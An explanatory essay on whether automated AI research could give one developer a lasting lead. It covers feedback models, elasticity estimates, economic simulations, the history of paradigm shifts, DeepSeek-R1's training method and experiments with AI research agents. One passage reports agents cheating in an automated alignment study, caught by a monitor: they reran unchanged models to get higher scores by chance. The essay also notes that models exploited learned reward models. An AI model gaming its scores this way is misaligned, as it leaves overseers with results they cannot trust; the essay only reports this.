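The field accelerates if K_s + K_c > 1, but the gap between developers grows only if K_s − K_c > 1. More spillover (a higher K_c) therefore speeds up the field while narrowing the gap.

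If K_s is 0.9 and K_c is 0.3, their sum is 1.2 and their difference is 0.6, so progress accelerates for both developers while the follower catches up. If K_s is 1.4 instead, the sum is 1.7 and the difference is 1.1, so progress still accelerates but the gap widens. The table shows the speeds near the starting point if vσ is 1 per year.

| Own feedback and spillover | Pace of both | Gap in capability | Follower's lag in time |
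|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | doubles in 3.5 years | halves in 1.7 years | halves in 14 months |
| 1.4 and 0.3 | doubles in 1 year | doubles in 7 years | halves in 14 months |

The last column shows the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, which is the gap divided by the pace. This time shrinks in both cases. Two cars that set off a minute apart and accelerate in the same way stay a minute apart, although the distance between them grows. If two equal developers learn nothing from each other, the follower's lag in months also stays constant, and any spillover reduces it. Self-amplification alone can therefore make a lead larger in capability, and so perhaps more valuable, but not longer in time. The lag grows only if the leader has something the follower lacks, such as more compute, a shorter development cycle or a discovery of its own.

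Delays change this somewhat. If spillovers take much longer to arrive than a developer's own improvements, the follower is always learning from the leader's earlier work, done when the lead was smaller. If spillovers come too late to matter, the capability gap grows whenever K_s alone is above 1.

#### A shift that both developers have

Suppose both developers are at x = 0.6, with K_s = 0.6 and K_c = 0.2. The difference is 0.4, so the gap is closing. If both then adopt the shift that moves X from 1 to 2, σ falls, and K_s and K_c rise by the same factor, to 2.1 and 0.7. The difference is now 1.4, so the gap begins to widen, even though neither developer kept anything from the other.

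A paradigm shift that both developers share makes the remaining lead more valuable but also ends it sooner. The follower's lag in months shrinks about three times as fast as before the shift, because both developers work faster and more knowledge spills over each month.

This assumes that the leader carries its full capability into the new paradigm. If the shift makes old advantages worthless, as the levelling view holds, the leader immediately loses part of its lead in x, and the higher feedback then acts on a smaller gap.

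#### A shift that only the leader has

If only the leader has the shift, its R is 2.1 and the follower's stays at 0.6. The leader also makes direct progress about three times as fast. Each month, the follower makes about a third of the progress it would make with the new method, so it falls about 20 days further behind. Four months of exclusivity would put it 2.7 months further behind, and a year about eight months. The follower also cannot get past X = 1 until it learns of the shift, however much research it does.

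Once the follower has the shift, its lag stops growing and spillovers begin to reduce it. Whether repeated wins build up a long lead depends on how much of the previous lead remains when the next shift arrives. Suppose the leader finds every shift first, one every two years, and keeps each to itself for four months. If the lag halves every 14 months in between, as in the table, the lag never gets much beyond four months. If spillovers are only a tenth as strong, it climbs towards two years. With no spillovers, it would grow by 2.7 months with each shift, without limit.

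While the leader has a shift to itself, it may also be more likely to find the next one. If discovery rates rise in proportion to the pace of research, a leader working three times as fast as an otherwise equal rival would be three times as likely to find it in any given month. This advantage would also end with the exclusivity period, unless the leader made the next discovery before then.

### How strong the feedback is now

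Tom Cunningham works at METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. With eight economists and other researchers he derived a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that one can compare with data. Their paper, from September 2026, rests on elasticities, which state by what percentage one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress in AI capability accelerates on its own if the product of three of them is above 1:

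1. The return to research: how much faster algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows faster.
2. The response of research effort to capability: how much more research a developer gets done because its AI is better.
3. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency: how much better the AI becomes when training needs less compute.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first elasticity to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The product exceeds 1 if the remaining elasticity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

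Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and staff productivity gains also overstate research gains, because research needs compute too. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough, but is strengthening.

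Both the return and the threshold are uncertain. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below a return of 9%. If research effort is now growing faster than threefold, the threshold rises instead. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

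The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may be well above it. If half of the fourfold gain (in logarithmic terms) had come with the last four points, each of those points would have been worth about 17%.

The condition has the same form as Burtsev's. If x is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the product of the three elasticities is his R, which is about 0.56 under the 9% estimate. The calculation uses growth rates for the whole industry, so this figure includes some of what developers learn from one another. In the two-developer example, it would be closer to K_s + K_c than to K_s. If that sum is 0.56, the difference K_s - K_c cannot be more than 1, and the gap between two otherwise equal developers should be closing. A private shift could reverse this, since widening the frontier as in the example above would multiply the leader's R by 3.5.

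Cunningham and colleagues remark that self-sustaining acceleration could open large gaps in power between companies with nearly equal technical skill. Their model doesn't include competing companies, so this doesn't follow from their equations. It could still be right, for the same reason that the distance between the two cars grows.

### Growth spurts and the work that is hard to check

A single measure of progress doesn't distinguish refinements from paradigm shifts, which is the distinction that matters most here. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord says it is a common mistake to treat AI research as mere hill-climbing, the repeated search for small changes that raise a score.

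Cunningham and colleagues allow for such a difference by splitting algorithmic efficiency into two parts and letting AI improve only one. Suppose that two necessary processes each use half of the compute in a training run. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the run needs 55% of the original compute; at a thousand times, it still needs just over 50%. Progress is fast at first and then stalls, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". A spurt also ends when the improvable part reaches a natural ceiling. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

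They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, for example in running a finished model more efficiently. Checking a new architecture can take much more. It may do worse than the old one in a small test but better at full scale, or the reverse, so testing it reliably can require a very large training run. A paradigm shift that consists of a new architecture therefore falls in the part of research where they expect automation to help least.

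During a growth spurt, even a huge advantage in research automation makes little difference to the final result. In the example above, a leader that has improved the easy half a thousandfold needs only about 9% less compute than a rival that has improved it tenfold. The rival catches up while the leader is stuck, and the next breakthrough has to come from work the leader hasn't automated.

A METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model gives some support to this picture. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding more. The agents reached this limit even though the task should have suited them, since it involved refining an existing process and each change could be tested quickly.

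The division between easy and hard work may not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to score well on narrow benchmarks could come across a much more data-efficient way to learn, perhaps one that lets a model update itself after release. That would be a paradigm shift under the broad definition, even though the system found it by hill-climbing. Checking could also take less compute, for instance if AI learned to predict full-scale results from small tests. The first developer to do this could search for architectures as fast as others tune code, and its advantage would then extend to paradigm shifts.

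### Whether compute holds automated researchers back

The leader's advantage in research automation also depends on how far automated researchers can make up for scarce experiment compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If it is above 1, more labour can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, the two are complements and extra labour soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu show that a software-only intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

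The elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour was estimated from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies' response shows how readily they swapped one for the other. The simple version of the model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. In the second version, a company needs experiments close to the size of its largest models, so each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. This version gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

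The two estimates imply very different advantages for a leader with ten times its rival's research labour and the same compute. If labour and compute have equal weight and the rival has them in balance, an elasticity of 2.58 gives the leader about 4.6 times the rival's effective research effort. With an elasticity of zero, the extra labour gives the leader no advantage, and the developer with the most chips does the most research.

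We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to guess at many salaries and at the chips each company used. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

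In the second version, the leader would gain most from automated researchers in the first months after a paradigm shift. A new method starts at the bottom of its own scaling curve, as Amodei points out, so its largest models are small at first. If they need a thousandth as much compute as the best models of the old kind, the same research compute allows a thousand times as many full-size experiments. Labour and ideas are then scarce, so automated researchers are most useful. Rivals with few chips can also take part most easily in these months.

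Greater compute can protect the leader later on. Gundlach and colleagues found that some past algorithmic advances pay off only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithm and T training compute. Suppose the leader has T = 10 and a rival has T = 3, and a new method raises A from 3 to 10 for both. The leader's capability goes from 30 to 100, while the rival's stays at 9. Secrecy hardly matters for such a shift, because the rival cannot benefit from the method until it has more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have favoured large-scale methods simply because they had growing amounts of compute. A researcher short of chips would have reason to look for different methods.

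### Leads that income and hardware sustain

The RAND model covers a longer period and a broader kind of advantage. Sytsma models a leading bloc and a following bloc, each of which could be a single country, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and the hardware available to run it. Together with ordinary capital, these determine the gap in income. The leader has what he calls a "decisive economic advantage" when the gaps reinforce one another and widen until the follower cannot realistically restore the balance.

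Each gap has some tendency to change by itself. The technology gap closes as knowledge spreads and the follower imitates. If it closes at a rate of 14% a year, it halves in about five years. The gaps can nevertheless widen in three ways:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI improves AI so strongly that the technology gap feeds on itself.
- In a development flywheel, wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. The gap grows if the product of these two effects is greater than the product of the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps close. With both gaps closing at 20% a year, the second product is only 0.04, so two effects of just over 0.2 each are enough.
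- In a hardware moat, the leader's higher income pays for more data centres, which allow wider use and faster learning. This can continue although the technology itself spreads to the follower.

The first case occurs when K_s − K_c > 1. In the example with K_s = 1.4 and K_c = 0.3, the gap compounds at a rate of 0.1 a year, the same rate that Sytsma uses to illustrate an intelligence explosion.

He ran 4,000 simulations with different combinations of values. The blocs converged in 20% to 24% of them, depending on the length of the leader's head start and how quickly investment responds. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of these cases, 96% involved an intelligence explosion. The hardware moat accounted for 80 cases and the development flywheel for two. A summary article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold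 gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

Sytsma drew the values evenly from wide ranges, so these percentages are not probabilities. The rate at which the technology gap reinforces itself, for example, ranged from −0.3 to 0.5. Any positive rate makes the gap grow without limit in his model, and five eighths of that range is positive, so much of the result follows from the choice of range.

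The upper end of the range is also open to question. Sytsma derived it by estimating how much faster a leader with automated research would progress and assuming that a quarter of this speed-up would persist after imitation and spillovers. This calculation adds a constant amount to the logarithmic gap each year, but in the model the rate multiplies the existing logarithmic gap. The two agree only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead, and beyond that the model widens the gap faster than the calculation supports. Sytsma also notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, the gap would level off at a very large size.

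In Sytsma's model, lengthening the head start from three months to 24 barely changed the share of simulations in which the blocs converged. With fast investment, the longer head start raised the share that reached a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. A paradigm shift that one side keeps to itself for a while is a head start of this kind. In the model, it makes a growing gap much larger, but a gap that was closing resumes closing when the head start ends.

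The leader's larger stock of chips could keep it ahead even if a rival made the next breakthrough. The rival would have to run its better method on the chips it owns, while the leader could copy the method and run it on many more. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar loop for a single company, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, published by Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare three feedback loops: better software, better chip designs, and more chip production. They expect AI to take over the software loop first, and that loop also has the shortest delays, because training a model takes less time than building a factory. An explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country. An explosion that also needed new chips and factories would spread power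 across many countries and industries, because the leading developer would depend on suppliers that also sell to its rivals.

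## Where past shifts in AI came from

The levelling view assumes that paradigm shifts used to happen more or less at random, so a trailing developer had a fair chance of making the next one. "At random" could mean that every research group was equally likely to find a shift, or that each group's chance was proportional to its effort. Under the second meaning, rich developers would have made most of the shifts long before AI systems could help with research.

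### Six changes and their finders

The table includes three changes already discussed: the transformer, pretraining and reasoning models. The others are deep convolutional networks, which recognise what a picture shows; chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer; and the Chinchilla rebalancing, in which developers began to shift compute from larger models to more training text. Each date is that of the first public paper, result or release.

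| Change | Finder and its standing | Others close | Time to first public match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional networks (October 2012) | Three people at the University of Toronto with two gaming graphics cards | A Swiss group had won smaller image-recognition contests with such networks in 2011 | About a year: most leading entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest used them |
| Transformer (June 2017) | Eight researchers, nearly all at Google, which had more staff and chips than almost anyone | Facebook had published a different fast translation design a month earlier | None to speak of: Google published method and code, and OpenAI built its first GPT on them within a year |
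| Large-scale language-model pretraining (June 2018 to May 2020) | OpenAI, smaller than Google but with $1 billion from Microsoft from 2019 | Google's BERT came four months after the first GPT | About 15 months for GPT-3 (AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1) |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (January 2022) | Google, with some of the largest models of the time | MIT and Google researchers had published a similar "scratchpad" method two months earlier | Immediate for anyone with access to a large model |
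| Chinchilla rebalancing (March 2022) | DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company and rich in compute | OpenAI had studied the same question in 2020 and reached a different answer | 11 months (Meta's LLaMA) |
| Reasoning models (September 2024) | OpenAI, at or near the front | DeepSeek had published part of its later recipe seven months before | Two months for a DeepSeek preview, four for R1 |

Only the first shift came from a small group outside the big companies. Google and DeepMind, which share an owner, made three of the other five and OpenAI made two, so groups clearly did not all have an equal chance. Chances in proportion to effort fit the record much better. If OpenAI and the owner of Google and DeepMind together held 60% of the total discovery rate, they would make all five later shifts 8% of the time. If they held 95%, they would do so 77% of the time. Five cases are too few to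 tell these shares apart, or to show whether the largest developer made more of the discoveries than its share of effort would predict.

The group that discovered a shift often didn't profit from it the most. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI used it to overtake Google in language models. This is the best example in the table of a developer gaining from a shift it didn't discover. Within months of its success, the Toronto group sold its small company to Google.

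The delays also suggest that cost can protect a discovery better than secrecy. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper, but rivals still took over a year to train a model of the same size. DeepSeek matched o1 in four months, even though OpenAI had kept most of the model's method secret.

The list is debatable because it works backwards from today's language models, which leaves out good ideas that nobody pursued. A broader history of AI would give universities more credit. A Montreal group introduced the attention mechanism, the transformer's main ingredient, in 2014, and researchers at Stanford and Berkeley developed the diffusion models behind most image generators. Chain-of-thought prompting and the Chinchilla rebalancing are arguably refinements rather than paradigm shifts. People made all six changes with little help from AI, so the record provides a baseline for judging automated research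 but almost no evidence about its effects.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 with a short account of how it worked. The company said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and reported that scores rose with both more of this training and more thinking time per question. It published a few complete chains of thought as examples but otherwise showed users only summaries, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. It did not disclose the learning algorithm, the reward or the training data.

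Outsiders had to guess the rest of o1's method. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, splits the problem into preparing the starting model, designing the reward, searching for good solutions and learning from them. It recommends dense rewards, which guide the model throughout a solution, and warns that projects which only imitate o1's reasoning style cannot surpass the model they copy. By December, *o1-Coder* (2024), an attempt to replicate o1 for programming, could list nine other projects and six industrial releases, including early reasoning models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

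DeepSeek's training method turned out to be simpler than the roadmap. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built from the pretrained V3 model. For the first, R1-Zero, the researchers skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate human solutions, because they suspected that human habits would limit what it could discover. They gave it questions whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

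The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples 16 answers to each question and compares them with one another. Answer i, with reward r_i, gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation by doing without the second model, usually about as large as the first, that the standard algorithm uses to estimate how well an answer is going.

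Over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, R1-Zero's accuracy on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work without being shown how. But its answers mixed Chinese with English and were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training for R1, which raised the mathematics score to 79.8% and greatly improved the model's general usefulness.

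DeepSeek thus knew from OpenAI that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked and kept improving with scale. It had to work out for itself that simple checks on the final answer were enough. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during long training runs, and their recipe uses no separate search procedure. DeepSeek already had much of the rest of what it needed. It had published GRPO in February 2024, so it was working on reinforcement learning for mathematics well before o1 appeared. It also had V3, a base model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments).

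OpenAI's models may have helped DeepSeek indirectly. Guo and colleagues write that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers generated by OpenAI models. They say DeepSeek did not add such text on purpose, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

OpenAI's lead was probably longer than the four months between o1-preview and R1, because a company makes a discovery before it releases a product based on it. Reuters reported in November 2023 that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve some mathematical problems, and in July 2024 that its successor, Strawberry, was aimed at reasoning. If Q* already contained the essential idea, OpenAI had it to itself for at least a year. Most of that year passed before rivals had any public proof that the idea worked. A leader that kept its best systems for its own research could delay that proof for as long as it was willing to go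 without the sales.

R1 had no exclusivity period because DeepSeek released the models along with the recipe, so any developer could start from its result. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version in Nature, also provides data samples and smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

### Discoveries with several finders

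The overlap between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's work fits an old pattern in science. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that two or more people normally make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries with a single finder are the exceptions that need explaining. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two finders, 51 had three and 34 had between four and nine. The pattern included great scientists such as Lord Kelvin, who acknowledged that others had also made at least 32 of his discoveries. Merton concluded that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries without him.

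Merton's list contains only multiples, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all discoveries they make up. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price showed that chance alone could produce a similar pattern. If 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples, then on average no one reaches for 368 of the apples, one man reaches for each of another 368, and two or more reach for each of the other 264. About 184 of those 264 have exactly two men reaching for them and 61 have exactly three, close to Merton's counts.

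In Price's picture, faster research also makes it less likely that the leader alone finds an idea. Suppose the leader makes half of the 1,000 attempts and its rivals make the other half. The rivals then miss 61% of the ideas, including 61% of those the leader finds. If everybody makes ten times as many attempts at the same stock of ideas, the rivals miss less than 1%. They would almost certainly find any idea the leader finds, and the leader's only advantage is that it may find it sooner. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which would be false if automated researchers shared a model, and that all ideas are equally easy to find, which would be false if only stronger AI could find some shifts.

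### Small teams and large ones

A different body of evidence suggests that small groups have a special talent for paradigm shifts. The best-known study is Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which Nature published in revised form in 2019. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects with an index based on citations:

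D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later works that cite a given paper but none of its references, N_B the number that cite both, and N_R the number that cite only the references. If 50 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both and 30 cite only the older work, D is (50 − 20)/100, or 0.3. A high value means the new paper has displaced what came before it, while a negative value means it has mainly developed earlier work.

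Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one person to fifty. Single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Almost two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers controlled for subject and compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas, and their work took longer to attract attention.

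Critics say that the index itself produces much of this result. Larger teams cite more references, which makes later papers more likely to cite at least one of those references too, and this lowers D. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) controls for this and for changes in citation practice, and reports a slight rise in disruption with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 is only 0.09 standard deviations, hardly more than noise. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defend the original finding with their own controls. They attribute contrary results to counting citations for only five years, when small teams' ideas may need a decade or more to attract them.

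In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie analysed 47 million papers and deleted references at random until the lists were of similar length for teams of every size. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. It ranks Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs above ordinary papers far more reliably than the old index. The new index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

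Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index gives almost every important paper a high score, including those that extended earlier work. Of 107 Nobel papers that the old index classes as developmental, the new one classes 106 as disruptive. They also find that large teams more often produce strongly developmental papers even when the number of references is the same. This is weaker than the original claim because it concerns the 5% of papers with the lowest scores, and large teams could produce more of those without producing fewer of the most disruptive ones. For now, the citation data don't settle whether small teams are better at making breakthroughs.

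These findings are a poor guide to AI in any case. The original study covers journal papers, while computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and Wu and colleagues list computing among the few consistent exceptions to their pattern. Small teams can also work within large organisations. Eight people at Google wrote the transformer paper. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta likewise credits the breakthroughs at Bell Labs and Xerox PARC to small groups that large institutions protected. A leading developer can set up such groups and give each of them automated researchers.

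It is less certain whether automated research would let the leading developer pursue unpopular ideas. Wu and colleagues found that small teams with government funding were no more disruptive than large teams, perhaps because funders prefer safe proposals or because the teams had to keep to their plans. AI may also narrow the range of topics that researchers explore. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but collectively covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. A leader with many automated researchers might therefore produce far more work and still neglect the unfashionable ideas that lead to a paradigm shift.

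### Ideas that need scale to show their worth

A small group that has the right idea may be unable to prove it. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, but they didn't transform image recognition until researchers had enough labelled pictures and fast enough chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the value of a new method depends on scale.

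"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the older LSTM design, which reads text one word at a time, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

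Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. They put it at about 77 times at the training budgets of 2017. At those of 2023, they estimate these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 times | 16% |
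| All other changes studied | 2.6 times | 12% |

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360 times. Two changes account for 88% of the progress that the study could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At very small training budgets, all the progress since 2012 may come to only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that ten years of Moore's law would give.

These are large extrapolations, because the biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The two changes still account for most of the explained gain if the measured difference in scaling is off by a quarter in either direction. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage. The study also left out better training data, which may explain part of the missing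 progress. It left out reinforcement learning too, though Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that reasoning models were worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

If most progress comes from a few large changes, who finds them matters more than a count of discoveries would suggest. A rival that made 95 of the next 100 improvements could still fall behind if it missed the one large change among them.

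The dependence on scale also makes good ideas hard to recognise. A hypothetical architecture might be only 0.8 times as efficient as the current one in a small test, but improve by half relative to it with each tenfold increase in compute. With 100,000 times as much compute, it would be about six times as efficient. A group that had only enough compute for the small test would sensibly abandon the new architecture. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of such methods but don't identify one.

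Some past advances were hard to recognise in small experiments. OpenAI's older rule for dividing compute between model size and training data is about as efficient as the Chinchilla rule in the range OpenAI had tested, and the difference appears only in larger runs. Even a leading laboratory therefore got the rule wrong, partly because its experiments were too small. Chain-of-thought prompting gave little or no benefit in models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters, so a university with only small models might have tried it and dropped it. The transformer was easier to recognise because it beat the best translation systems in a first test that took little compute, though that test didn't show how much more it would gain from scale.

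A small group in this position can publish its idea, join a larger company or sell to one. In each case, a developer with more compute may end up with most of the benefit, as happened with the Toronto group. The leader therefore doesn't have to think of every shift itself. If promising ideas are public but unproven, its automated researchers can build and test hundreds of them, and it can use its experiment compute to try the best ones at a larger scale than others can. It could then be the first to know which ideas work, and it wouldn't have to publish the results.

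Even the leading developer doesn't have enough chips to run a large test of every idea that fails a small one, so it still has to choose well. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital may slow that growth. If AI could predict full-scale results from small tests, the leader could skip many of the large ones, but a rival with the same ability could also get by with far fewer chips.

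## Experiments on AI systems doing open-ended research

The historical record can't show whether AI systems could make the next paradigm shift. Experiments come closer, and they differ mainly in how much the researchers decide in advance. In the simplest, researchers give the AI system a number to improve and a program that measures it. In the most open, they give it only a question, and it has to decide what would count as a good answer. None of these experiments tests a search for a new paradigm, in which the system would also have to choose the question.

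### Fixed targets

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 agent, keeps a collection of candidate programs. A language model proposes changes to their code, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Thousands of proposals were usually enough for one problem. AlphaEvolve sped up a central operation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. People at Google chose the problems and wrote the tests, and the approach works only where a program can score every attempt.

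Anthropic gives successive Claude models the same task of speeding up code that trains a small language model. It reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. If the speed-up grew at a steady percentage rate, a developer four months behind would have reached only about 18 times by April 2026, so a short lag in models can make a large difference to this kind of work.

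If the amount of computation stayed the same, a 52-fold gain means that the starting code used at most 2% of the chip's capacity. A leading laboratory's real training code wastes far less capacity, so the same skill would improve it much less. This kind of ceiling ends what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

Agents have beaten human experts at other tasks with a fixed score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including training a GPT-2-level model faster and improving the tools that an automated researcher uses. In METR's similar experiment, however, people kept finding improvements after the agents had stopped.

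### Set problems with a free choice of method

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) fixed the measure of success but let the AI choose the method. They picked ten well-known faults of language models, such as deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small model with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. It could use any method except copying answers from a stronger model.

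Each benchmark measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these percentages over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on a third scores 17%, while an ordinary average would be 34%. The geometric mean therefore favours methods that reduce the fault in general over methods that work well on only one test.

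The agents reduced all ten faults, and the gains held on a hidden benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This cost about $130 in model fees, at about $4 an hour per agent, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

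This comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after each test and the people couldn't. The winning method was also the best of about 150, so luck accounts for part of its margin. In a fairer comparison that bears more directly on research taste, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. A good starting point seems to matter little when a quick test can score every attempt.

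In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. It tried more than 50 new sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A model can therefore do useful research on its own successor without being the best model available. A rival a few months behind could presumably run the same kind of search.

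All these results depend on scores that already existed. Chen and colleagues note that the agents would have nothing to improve if a fault had no benchmark, and that the search would be much slower for faults that appear only over days of work. Some agents also tried to cheat, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly for rerunning an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

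### Open questions

The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, generates a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

One success out of three is weak evidence because peer review is erratic. NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of being accepted, at least one of three will be accepted 49% of the time. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

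Kirgis and colleagues therefore turned to judges who already knew the problem well. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, then had an author of the original paper review what the agent wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for.

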